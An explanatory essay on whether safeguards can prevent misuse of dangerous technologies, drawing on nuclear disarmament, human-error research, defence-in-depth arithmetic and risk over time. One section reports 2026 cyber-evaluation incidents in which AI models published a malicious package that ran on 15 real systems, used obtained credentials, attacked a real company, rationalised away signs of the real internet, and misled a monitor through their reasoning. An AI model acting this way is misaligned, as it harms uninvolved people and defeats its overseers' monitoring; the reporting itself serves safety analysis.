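# Can Any Safeguard Fully Prevent Misuse of a Dangerous Technology, or Does Only Not Producing It Avoid the Risk?

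## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

Some technologies can kill many people if someone misuses them or makes a mistake. Societies usually respond with safeguards, which are devices, rules and procedures meant to stop an existing technology from causing harm. Examples include a trigger lock, a licence, a launch code, and an artificial intelligence (AI) model's trained refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen. Because safeguards sometimes fail, a number of people, including a former US defence secretary and a general who once commanded nuclear forces, have concluded that the only sure way to avoid the misuse of a dangerous technology is not to produce it. The argument is best known from the debate over nuclear disarmament, and versions of it now appear in discussions of AI.

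Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause wrongful harm. Murder with a gun is misuse, but a gun going off while its owner cleans it is an accident. Human error is an unintended failure by someone who designs, guards or operates a technology. It can lead to an accident, as when a careless owner shoots himself, or to misuse, as when he leaves the gun where a murderer finds it. Non-production means not making the technology at all. Governments that allow a technology to be made can still limit who may make it, how much of it and from what materials (production control), or who may hold or use it (access control). Licensing a gun factory is production control, and a background check on a buyer is access control. Residual risk is the risk that remains when all the safeguards are in place.

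### The argument in steps

1. The people who guard or use a technology make errors, and some people mean harm.
2. Every safeguard depends on people.
3. So every safeguard can fail.
4. With enough time or enough users, one will fail, and somebody will misuse the technology.
5. Nobody can misuse a technology that nobody has produced.
6. So only non-production avoids misuse.

The claim that every safeguard depends on people applies even to a lock, which does not get tired or take bribes, because people design it, install it and hold the key. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, call this "bottlenecking". Safety mechanisms for AI depend on the regulators who set the rules, the programmers who write the safety code and the devices that cut the power, and they think there is a realistic limit to how reliable any of these can become.

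Nearly anything can fail, so the argument needs a further reason to expect that safeguards will fail. Repetition makes failure practically certain. A small yearly chance of failure that never shrinks adds up to a large one over a long enough period, and a tiny fraction of malicious people becomes a large number once millions hold the technology. Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), call that fraction the "apocalyptic residual" and say that some people will always choose any given act, however immoral or self-defeating. They imagine a world of "easy nukes", in which one aggrieved person could build a nuclear weapon undetected in a basement workshop. It would be very hard to deny that somebody in that world would use one. In the actual world, a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which few organisations can make, and very few people are in a position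 to misuse one. The strength of this step from "can fail" to "will fail" therefore varies a lot from one technology to the next.

The argument has a smaller gap at the same point. A safeguard can fail without leading to misuse, because someone must also exploit the failure. An unlocked armoury does no harm until a thief tries the door, unless the person who holds the key intends to misuse the weapons.

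It is true almost by definition that nobody can misuse a technology that has not been produced, but this holds only if nobody anywhere has produced it. A country that gives up a weapon removes the risk that its own officers will misuse it, but not the risk from its neighbours' weapons.

### Zero risk, and what to do about it

The conclusion has a strict reading and a practical one, which are easy to confuse. The strict reading is that only not producing the technology reduces the risk of misuse to zero. The practical reading is that we should therefore not produce it.

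If safeguards always leave some risk, the strict reading follows. That reading is also true of kitchen knives, cars and aeroplanes, which hardly anyone wants to give up. Cappelen and colleagues themselves point out that maintenance checklists may have helped bring about larger aircraft, and so deadlier crashes, but that most people agree the benefits of mass transport far outweigh the occasional disaster.

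Even if only not producing a technology brings the risk of misuse to zero, the case for banning it needs further premises. The harm has to be so large that even a small residual risk is intolerable. The benefits people would give up have to be worth less than the harm they would avoid. And people have to obey the ban, or at least the world must not be worse off when somebody breaks it.

A writer in Quillette (2026) accepts that artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might escape control and destroy everyone, but rejects the conclusion that it should not be built. The writer cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of that conclusion, and objects that not building it would mean giving up problem-solving power that could save lives. The writer rejects abolishing nuclear weapons on similar grounds, arguing that abolition could itself bring devastation. Readers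 may well think this overrates the benefits, but evidence about human error cannot settle that disagreement.

The argument depends on the premise that a ban on production would hold. But a ban is a set of rules that people write, inspect and enforce, so the reasoning against safeguards applies to it too. Anyone who argues against production because people are fallible has to explain why people would uphold a ban more reliably than they would safeguard a weapon.

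Not producing a technology can mean three different things. People may never invent it, so that nobody knows how to make it. They may know how to make it but never do so, as is the case for most states with nuclear weapons. Or they may stop production and dismantle what they have, as South Africa did with its small nuclear arsenal. Only the first leaves no knowledge or materials behind. A state that has dismantled its bombs still has engineers who remember how to build them, and it may still have the fissile material. The first option has been closed for nuclear weapons since 1945, whereas people who say "don't build it" about superintelligence are asking for work to stop before it exists anywhere.

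### The Canberra Commission

The Canberra Commission on the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons, which the Australian government set up in November 1995, made the clearest early statement of the argument. According to Peace and Health Blog's *Thirty years on* (2026), its 17 members included the physicist and disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat, the former French prime minister Michel Rocard and the oceanographer Jacques-Yves Cousteau. General Lee Butler, who was responsible for all US strategic nuclear forces until 1994, was also a member.

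The Canberra Commission (1996) wrote that the idea that states could keep nuclear weapons for ever and never use them, by accident or by decision, "defies credibility". It said that "the only complete defence is the elimination of nuclear weapons", together with an assurance that nobody will ever produce them again. The assurance matters as much as the elimination because a state that dismantles its weapons could otherwise start building them again the following year.

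The commissioners based their argument more on error than on malice. They worried about accidental detonation, miscalculation by a leader in a crisis, and unauthorised use by people with access to the weapons, of which only the last is clearly misuse. They counted about 100 reported accidents between 1945 and 1980 that damaged nuclear weapons and could have caused an unintended detonation. They also noted that some forces could launch on warning of an attack, which left leaders a few minutes to judge whether the warning was real, and that false alarms had occurred, though never during a severe crisis.

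They had less history to draw on for misuse. They feared that political upheaval in a nuclear state could break its controls on weapons and material. They quoted a Harvard study on how terrorists might use a hundred pounds of highly enriched uranium, a lump roughly the size of a grapefruit, to build a bomb of a simple, well-known design with the force of 10,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. In their view, deterrence fails against a terrorist group because it may have no identifiable asset to target.

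None of the hundred or so accidents set off a nuclear explosion, and the commissioners credited the people who managed the weapons. The record shows that the safeguards were often under strain, but it isn't enough on its own to show that one of them was bound to fail.

But the Commission also argued for the premises that the practical reading needs, so its case does not depend on the strict reading. It held that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. It also held that they have no military use against a comparably armed opponent except to deter that opponent's nuclear weapons, a benefit that would disappear if nobody had any. It acknowledged that no system for verifying a ban provides absolute certainty and that "some risk will have to be accepted". It thought the rational course was to compare the risk that deterrence fails in a world of thousands of warheads with the risk that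 a cheating state assembles a secret force before anyone exposes it. It judged the first risk to be vastly greater.

So by the Commission's own account, elimination is not quite a complete defence. It replaces a large risk with a smaller one, and how much smaller depends on the comparison. Some defenders of nuclear weapons would compare the risk of a state cheating with the risk from a few modest arsenals in experienced hands, rather than from thousands of warheads on alert. The commissioners answered by predicting that more states would acquire the weapons and the arms race would start again. Without that prediction, the two risks are much harder to rank.

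The commissioners also saw value in partial measures. They wanted the nuclear states to take their forces off alert and separate warheads from missiles. They wanted states to stop producing fissile material for explosives, which is production control, and to keep sensitive material and equipment away from anyone who would misuse them, which is largely access control. They expected the immediate steps, such as taking forces off alert, to reduce the risk of nuclear war significantly, and thought that even a world with small nuclear arsenals would be safer than the world was in 1996.

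In June 1998 the New Agenda Coalition, a group of governments led by Ireland and New Zealand, quoted the sentence about complete defence in full in a declaration. Gareth Evans, who was Australia's foreign minister when the Commission began its work, recounts this in *The Canberra Commission On The Elimination Of Nuclear Weapons* (2000). In November 1998 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in the coalition's language by 118 votes to 18, with 38 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against it.

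### McNamara on human fallibility

Robert McNamara, a member of the Commission, had been US Secretary of Defense during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War*, he draws the lesson from the crisis that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". McNamara (2003) used nearly the same wording in a list of lessons he drew up himself. The word "indefinite" is important because he predicts only that error will lead to nuclear war if people and the weapons stay together long enough, not that it will do so this year or next.

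He also told Morris why he treated nuclear weapons as special. Commanders in ordinary wars make mistakes that kill thousands and learn from them, he said, but with nuclear weapons there will be no learning period, because a single mistake destroys nations. Many safeguards of other kinds also improve because somebody studies how they failed, which can't happen if the first failure leaves no chance to try again.

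McNamara's evidence was the Cuban missile crisis. The CIA had reported that the nuclear warheads had not yet reached Cuba, and American planners prepared 1,080 sorties for the first day of air attacks. At a meeting in Havana in January 1992, McNamara learned that 162 warheads had been on the island during the crisis, and that Fidel Castro had recommended that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, use them. Rational people with a superpower's resources had been wrong about the most important fact. But this is only one case, it ended without a war (by luck, McNamara thought), and it illustrates error and misjudgement far more than misuse.

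McNamara stated the strict version of the argument in a talk at Stanford University in October 2004, saying, "The only way to eliminate the risk is to eliminate nuclear weapons", as the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation reported. The article that grew out of the talk, *Apocalypse Soon* (McNamara, 2005), was less absolute. It urged action towards the "elimination — or near elimination" of nuclear weapons, and near elimination would leave some risk. Much of his alarm in the article was about how quickly a launch decision had to be made. When he was defense secretary, the commander of US strategic bombers and missiles had to answer a special telephone by the third ring. The commander then had two or three minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was valid, and about ten more to reach the president, advise him and pass on his decision. A slower procedure would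 remove some of that danger even if the number of warheads stayed the same.

### Guns, nuclear weapons and AI side by side

The everyday form of the argument is that people have never managed to keep guns away from murderers and have nearly stumbled into nuclear war, so they will not manage to keep AI from those who would misuse it and should not build it. Some writers use similar examples without drawing that conclusion. An essayist in The Nation lists weapons that human intelligence has invented, from the spear to the AR-15 rifle, and renames that intelligence "Less Than Artificial Intelligence". David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute discussed guns, nuclear weapons and AI together in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (July 2026), republished by the website Open Forum as *Balance of terror*. He compared unrestricted access to the most advanced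 AI with handing "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. But he added that AI, unlike a gun or a nuclear bomb, might also help solve many of humanity's greatest problems, and he argued for careful regulation of access. An Irish Times columnist, in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), defends the comparison with nuclear weapons and thinks regulation of AI will most likely fail, but wants governments to attempt it anyway.

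For AI, the claim that safeguards fail is supported by the example of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, change and run. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that once such models have dangerous capabilities, it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them, since a user can delete the code that imposes safety conditions or train the model further until it loses its safety training. He also says that open-weight models speed up research, including safety research, and spread power more widely. His point is most directly an argument against releasing the weights of a dangerous model. Whether it is also an argument against making the model depends on how well the developer could protect the weights from thieves and its own staff.

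Cappelen and colleagues start from a stronger premise, that AI safety is certain to fail at some point, and reach a different conclusion. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They compare AI to a rock climber who is sure to fall. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher, so she falls further. In the same way, safety measures delay the first failure until the system is more powerful and the failure is worse, so on this reasoning we should withhold them. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and discuss several replies, including that safety might improve faster than the danger grows and that people might limit the damage when a failure comes. A critic of the non-production argument could also make both replies. Even if failure is certain, that doesn't settle whether to build AI, because someone could take it as a reason to build AI without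 safeguards, so that it fails early, rather than as a reason not to build it.

The main counter-argument is that a safeguard should be judged by how much harm it prevents. Controls on production and access can greatly reduce the risk, and so be well worth having, even if they sometimes fail. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) made this case for a device that would lock a soldier's trigger when it recognises a child. The contributor asked for "aggregate harm reduction, not perfect prevention", and pointed out that people still fit steering-wheel locks although a determined thief can tow the car away.

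## Is human error inevitable, and can several layers of safeguards make up for it?

How much harm a safeguard prevents depends on how often the people responsible for it make mistakes, and on what other safeguards are in place when they do. Researchers have studied both questions for decades, mostly in power stations, cockpits and hospitals. Nearly everyone in those settings wants things to go well, so the findings apply more easily to accidents than to misuse.

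### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts into four classes. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly, as when a nurse reaches for one vial and picks up the one next to it. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to reopen a valve after maintenance. In a mistake, a person does what he meant to do but the plan was wrong, as when a doctor correctly administers the treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have. A violation is a deliberate departure from safe practice. Most violators mean no harm. They skip a check because it is slow and nothing happened the last time they skipped it. Reason treated sabotage separately because a saboteur intends the damage as well as the violation.

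Each class needs a different remedy. Telling skilled workers to be careful does little to prevent slips, because skill lets people act without much thought, and that is when slips happen. Changing the equipment works better. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of colour-coded wires and plugs that fit only the right socket. Mistakes call for better information or a second opinion, and violations often call for a procedure that people can follow and still finish on time.

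Engineers estimate how often people will make mistakes using human reliability analysis, which assigns each kind of task a probability of error. HEART, a method that the ergonomist Jeremy Williams published in the 1980s, gives about 1 in 2,500 for a familiar, well-designed task done by a practised person with time to correct slips. The figure is 1 in 50 for a routine, rapid task that requires little skill, and slightly more than 1 in 2 for an unfamiliar task done at speed by someone with no real idea of the consequences. A shortage of time for noticing and correcting errors can multiply a figure by as much as 11. These numbers come partly from experiments and partly from expert judgement, so they are rough estimates. None of these probabilities is zero, but the highest is more than a thousand times the lowest, mostly because of conditions that an employer can change.

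Reason also distinguished active failures from latent ones. The nurse with the wrong vial commits an active failure, because she deals directly with the patient and the effect is immediate. The manager who bought two drugs in identical packaging created a latent failure, which may do no harm for years until somebody reaches for a vial in a hurry. Reason wanted investigators to look for latent failures instead of stopping at the person closest to the harm. *It is time to talk about people* quotes his premise that "errors are to be expected, even in the best organizations".

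### Louis Slotin's demonstration

On 21 May 1946, at a laboratory near Los Alamos, New Mexico, the Canadian physicist Louis Slotin, who had helped to assemble the first atomic bomb, was showing a colleague, Alvin Graves, how to bring a plutonium core close to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. The core sat inside a beryllium shell that reflected escaping neutrons back into it. Bringing the two halves of the shell closer together brought the core closer to criticality. Slotin held the upper half in his left hand, with his thumb through a hole in the top, and kept one edge raised on the tip of a screwdriver.

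The screwdriver moved and the shell closed. The people in the room saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw off the upper half, probably within half a second, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation. He died nine days later, and the seven other people in the room survived.

The movement of the screwdriver was a slip in Reason's sense. Slotin's colleague Philip Morrison called it "the usual slip of the hands" in a letter of 4 June, reproduced in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*.

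Slotin's method is harder to classify. He had just removed a shim, a spacer that held the two halves apart (Wellerstein, 2016, *The blue flash*), and the physicist Enrico Fermi had warned him that he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on with this work (The New Yorker, 2016, *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin*). Both facts suggest a violation. But Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was working across the room, reported a week later that everyone had "nominally complied with" the existing rules. The radiation monitors were running, observers were present, and Slotin had provided wedges to catch the shell if it slipped (report reprinted in Malenfant, 1996, *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*).

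Accounts differ on what happened to the wedges. Schreiber thought they had failed, Wellerstein writes that Slotin took the shim out, and the security guard remembered Slotin prising spacers loose with the screwdriver when it slipped. In all three, Slotin departed from safe practice, though he may not have broken a written rule, and his laboratory had let him do so before.

The latent failures were older. Nine months earlier, another physicist, Harry Daghlian, had dropped a metal brick onto the same core and died of the radiation. In response, the laboratory forbade anyone to do hazardous experiments alone. Malenfant notes that it adopted this one procedure, and faults the managers for not seeing that they needed effective controls.

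Because of the rule against working alone, other people were in the room on 21 May, but they didn't act as independent checks on Slotin. When he offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes", Schreiber joked that he would leave in that case, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. He wasn't serious because they all trusted Slotin's judgement. Schreiber wrote afterwards that nearly everyone present knew enough about such experiments to object, but that nobody had.

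### Multiplying the layers

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. James Reason compared the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up.

Suppose there are three layers and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one layer makes failure of the others no more likely, the chance that all three fail together is

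0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

Three mediocre safeguards seem to add up to an excellent one. But engineers have long known that the failures are rarely independent. A power cut can disable the alarm, the camera and the electric lock at the same moment. This is a common-cause failure, one fault or event that defeats several safeguards at once. The simplest way to allow for it is to assume that a fixed share of each layer's failures comes from causes that defeat every layer. If that share is 5%, the chance of losing all three layers to a common cause is

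0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

The other 95% of failures have to coincide by chance, which adds less than one in a million to the overall probability of failure. So a modest amount of dependence makes the whole arrangement about 500 times more likely to fail than in the first calculation.

| Arrangement (each layer fails 1 time in 100) | Chance that all layers fail |
|---|---|
| Three layers, all failures independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
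| Three layers, 5% of failures from a common cause | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Four layers, 5% of failures from a common cause | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Three layers, 1% of failures from a common cause | about 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth layer of safeguards adds almost no protection if it shares the weakness of the other three. Spending the money on making the existing layers less alike adds much more.

The same goes for people who check each other's work. The handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for US nuclear regulators in 1983 includes a formula for how much one person's error raises the chance of another's. By that formula, a checker who would miss 1 error in 100 when working alone misses about 6 in 100 of the errors that a colleague has already missed, even if the two influence each other only slightly. At Los Alamos in April 1952, two people separately calculated how much uranium they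 could safely put together, both made the same computational error, and the chain reaction went out of control.

Leveson and colleagues describe a worse effect in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and each joint had a second ring in case the first failed. The first ring's failure led the second to fail. The backup had also reassured managers when they decided to launch in cold weather, so it contributed to the loss. Leveson and colleagues rank duplicate safeguards among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. They prefer to remove the hazard where possible, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. This applies non-production to one ingredient instead of the whole technology.

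### Someone who tries again

In Reason's model, safeguards are slices of cheese whose holes open and close at random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the metaphor draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". A thief or a terrorist looks for the weakest safeguard, comes back when it is down, and bypasses any others he can, rather than waiting for the holes to line up by chance. He can also deliberately cause a common-cause failure by bribing the one employee who holds all the keys.

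And he can repeat himself. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000 and an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

After 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%. The three layers that share a common cause fail together about 1 time in 2,000, so a thousand attempts against them would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Against three independent layers, that chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

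The formula also applies to honest workers, who repeat their tasks thousands of times. But an operator who notices a slip tries to undo it, as Slotin did when he threw off the shell, and his colleagues help him, whereas an attacker who gets past one layer carries on to the next.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate the attacker's chances. Pushing the same locked door a thousand times amounts to one attempt, whereas an attacker who learns from each failure improves his odds. The calculation also leaves out the chance of getting caught, which makes a large difference. Suppose each attempt carries a 1 in 100 risk of arrest as well as a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. His chance of succeeding before he is arrested is then at most 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, however many attempts he plans. A defender who can't make the lock harder to break may still be able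 to reduce the risk by detecting more attempts. This helps most where attempts are visible and the attacker cares about arrest, and very little against someone who can practise unseen on his own copy of the lock.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no arrangement of layers of safeguards would be enough for some technologies, even if nobody attacked them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system would have a serious accident sooner or later, whoever ran it, if it was both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if small, separate failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone has time to understand it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought these properties made them inevitable, even if they were rare.

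His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which a *Book Review* written for a university course recounts. Two pumps in a cooling circuit stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the water couldn't get past valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown the valves were closed. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The control panel showed it as closed because the light registered only the command to close. All four failures occurred within 13 seconds. The operators did not stop the leak for 140 minutes, and by then a third of the coolant had gone.

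Each of these faults was ordinary on its own. Perrow argued that more backups would not have solved the problem, because a backup can also fail or be too small for the accident, and designers can provide only for failures they have thought of. He also saw a dilemma in running such a plant. Operators need freedom to improvise because the failures will surprise them. But managers need central control, because in a tightly coupled system one person's improvisation can disrupt everything else.

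He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought some other risky industries could continue with better designs and stricter regulation. He singled out the nuclear technologies because of the number of potential victims among bystanders and future generations, who had accepted none of the risk. His conclusion therefore depends on the size of the harm as well as the certainty of failure, as does the Canberra Commission's.

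Perrow (2011) returned to the question after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist". He also described how inspectors fail. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, US safety inspectors visited the company's plant in West Virginia and found nothing wrong. Nine months later, a similar leak there put about 135 people in hospital. The inspectors went back and found numerous violations.

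### High reliability, and Sagan's test

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organisations that had handled dangerous equipment for years with very few accidents, including US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and asked what they did differently. On a carrier, at least three people share control over the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may call off a landing. Staff in these organisations worry constantly about failure, study near misses, and defer in a crisis to whoever knows most rather than whoever ranks highest. The researchers concluded that organisations with such habits could avoid the accidents that Perrow thought unavoidable.

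Leveson and colleagues criticise both theories. Perrow ranks aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, yet airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He ranks manufacturing among the safest, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

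Later events have tended to support his critics, at least in the United States. He said there had been so few reactor disasters because there hadn't been time for them. In 1985 the US nuclear regulator estimated at least a 50% chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005, and no American reactor had one. A single outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, and Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 were far worse than Three Mile Island. But the American record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the accident rate is a fixed property of the technology.

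One weakness in the case for high reliability is that the researchers picked organisations with good records. Leveson and colleagues point out that the carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. Their technology had changed slowly, so the crews understood it almost completely. A sailor can safely call off a landing because the aircraft can fly round again. A firm racing to sell a product it only partly understands has none of these advantages.

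In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories by comparing their predictions about the organisations that handled US nuclear weapons with those organisations' records. This looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory, since there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a number of near-accidents, including false alarms, that outsiders had not known about, and he concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better.

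One of his cases shows how a backup can add a new danger. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base and one of its bombs had gone off, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they would have in a Soviet attack.

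In the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons for his pessimism: extra safety devices often introduce hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads trouble quickly, and the people in these organisations have their own interests to protect, which limits how much they learn from accidents.

Leveson and colleagues remark that the same near misses could be read as proof of luck or of good defences. This is fair, because in every near miss some layers failed and at least one held. To decide between the two readings, it would help to know how many layers were left each time and whether the one that held was meant to. The reason about learning seems the most damaging to the optimists, whose theory depends on organisations studying their near misses. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists learning from accidents and near misses among the features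 such organisations need. If officers hide the reports, there is no reason to expect the error rate to fall.

### The 2026 test misconfiguration

A series of accidents in 2026 began with an ordinary misunderstanding between two companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, tests how well each new model can hack into computers before releasing it. In these tests, the model has to break into a machine on what should be a closed network and retrieve hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company knew this until late July, although the earliest incident it describes dated from April.

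In one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

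In Reason's terms, the people who set up the tests made a mistake, because they did what they intended but acted on a false belief. The open connection then became a latent failure that remained for months. Anthropic lists several checks that might have exposed it, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic started its review only after another developer, OpenAI, disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. It found the first three incidents within a day or so of starting.

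Few other safeguards could have caught the error. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters it uses on its released models, because it wants to measure what a model can do without them, so safety depended mostly on containment. The remaining safeguard was the models' own judgement. One of them, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran that test from points partway through, the model usually kept going.

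In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It had changed its view by September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The assessment found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. All four occurred in environments that the same partner had built.

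The September assessment gives a clear example of a common-cause failure. Anthropic checked whether one of its automated monitors, itself an AI model, would have caught the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of the attacking model's actions when it could read that model's reasoning, which kept repeating that the environment was a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The false premise in the original instructions had passed through the model's reasoning to the monitor that was supposed to check the model.

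The accidents were also rare per run. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate might be low enough for a single test, but Anthropic runs tests in very large numbers, and a single run put malicious code on 15 strangers' computers.

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended. A correct configuration wouldn't have prevented a similar case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

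### What "inevitable" can mean

If a task carries any chance of error and people do it often enough, somebody will eventually get it wrong. No training, rule or machine has brought that chance to zero, and in this sense human error is inevitable. But the rate of error and the harm an error does can still change. Los Alamos is an example of the difference, because errors continued there after Slotin's death.

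Schreiber wanted experimenters to work by remote control wherever possible, with a fast device to stop the reaction, because he didn't believe new rules would prevent more accidents. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) records that the laboratory replaced hands-on experiments of this kind with remotely controlled machines. Between 1951 and 1960, at least five more chain reactions ran away in the laboratory's experiments with enriched uranium metal. The one in February 1951 produced about 30 times as many fissions as Slotin's, but nobody received any radiation from it, or when the two miscalculations coincided in 1952. When a still larger burst occurred in 1957, the operators were a quarter of a mile away. Experimenters elsewhere still died in such accidents, including two in the Soviet Union in 1968 and one in Russia in 1997.

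A change in procedure at Los Alamos didn't stop the accidents, but it did stop these experiments from killing people. This counts against an inference in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, which observes that government control did not stop nuclear accidents and suggests that regulation would therefore do little for AI safety.

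Malenfant warns alongside his own recommendations that procedures, analyses and safety mechanisms cannot give absolute assurance. Leveson and colleagues agree that the best way to keep a chemical plant from harming its neighbours is not to build it. But they add that this means going without the chemicals it would make, and that the hard part is deciding how much risk to accept in return for them.

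Distance protected people at Los Alamos because a small runaway reaction harms only those close to it. Perrow's case for abandoning a technology is strongest where the damage from a single failure can't be limited in this way, as McNamara thought was true of nuclear war. Distance protects much less against misuse, because someone who means to kill people will take the weapon to them.

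## Does a small yearly chance of misuse become a near certainty?

The formula for repeated attempts on a lock works equally well for years. Call the chance that somebody misuses a technology in any one year *p*, and suppose for now that it never changes. The chance of a year without misuse is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* such years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event in *n* years is whatever is left:

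1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |

A 1% chance of misuse each year gives an average of one misuse per century. Some centuries would have two or more and others none, so the chance of at least one in a given century is less than 100%.

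The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman has applied this reasoning to nuclear war since the 1980s. In *Nuclear War*, he compares relying on nuclear weapons to Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with one bullet in a 600-chambered revolver has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but he will die if he keeps playing. Adding chambers delays his death without preventing it. Delaying a war is still worth a lot to the people alive at the time, because cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the chance of a war within an 80-year lifetime from 55% to 8%.

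The calculation is still in use. At a 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates in Lindau, Germany, the physicist David Gross put the chance of nuclear war at about 2% a year. The headline of the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) gives the "half-life of our civilization" as 34 years, the time it takes for a constant 2% yearly risk to become an even chance of war.

The formula also applies to many holders instead of many years. Suppose each holder of a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year. With nine holders, the chance that at least one misuses it that year is about 1 in 110,000. With a million holders it is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. The risk depends only on the number of holders multiplied by the number of years, so a thousand holders over ten years carry the same risk as ten holders over a thousand years.

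This assumes that the holders act independently. If one crime inspires others, crimes come in clusters. For the same average number of crimes, more years then pass without any, and the remaining years have more of them.

### When the yearly chance changes

Everything so far depends on *p* staying the same. Statisticians call the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before, the hazard rate. If the hazard rates in successive years are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of getting through *n* years without an event is

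(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ) ≈ exp(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)).

The approximation is good as long as each rate is small, and it means that only the sum of the rates matters. The chance of never having an event shrinks to zero only if that sum grows without limit. A constant rate makes it do so by adding the same amount every year, but a falling rate may not.

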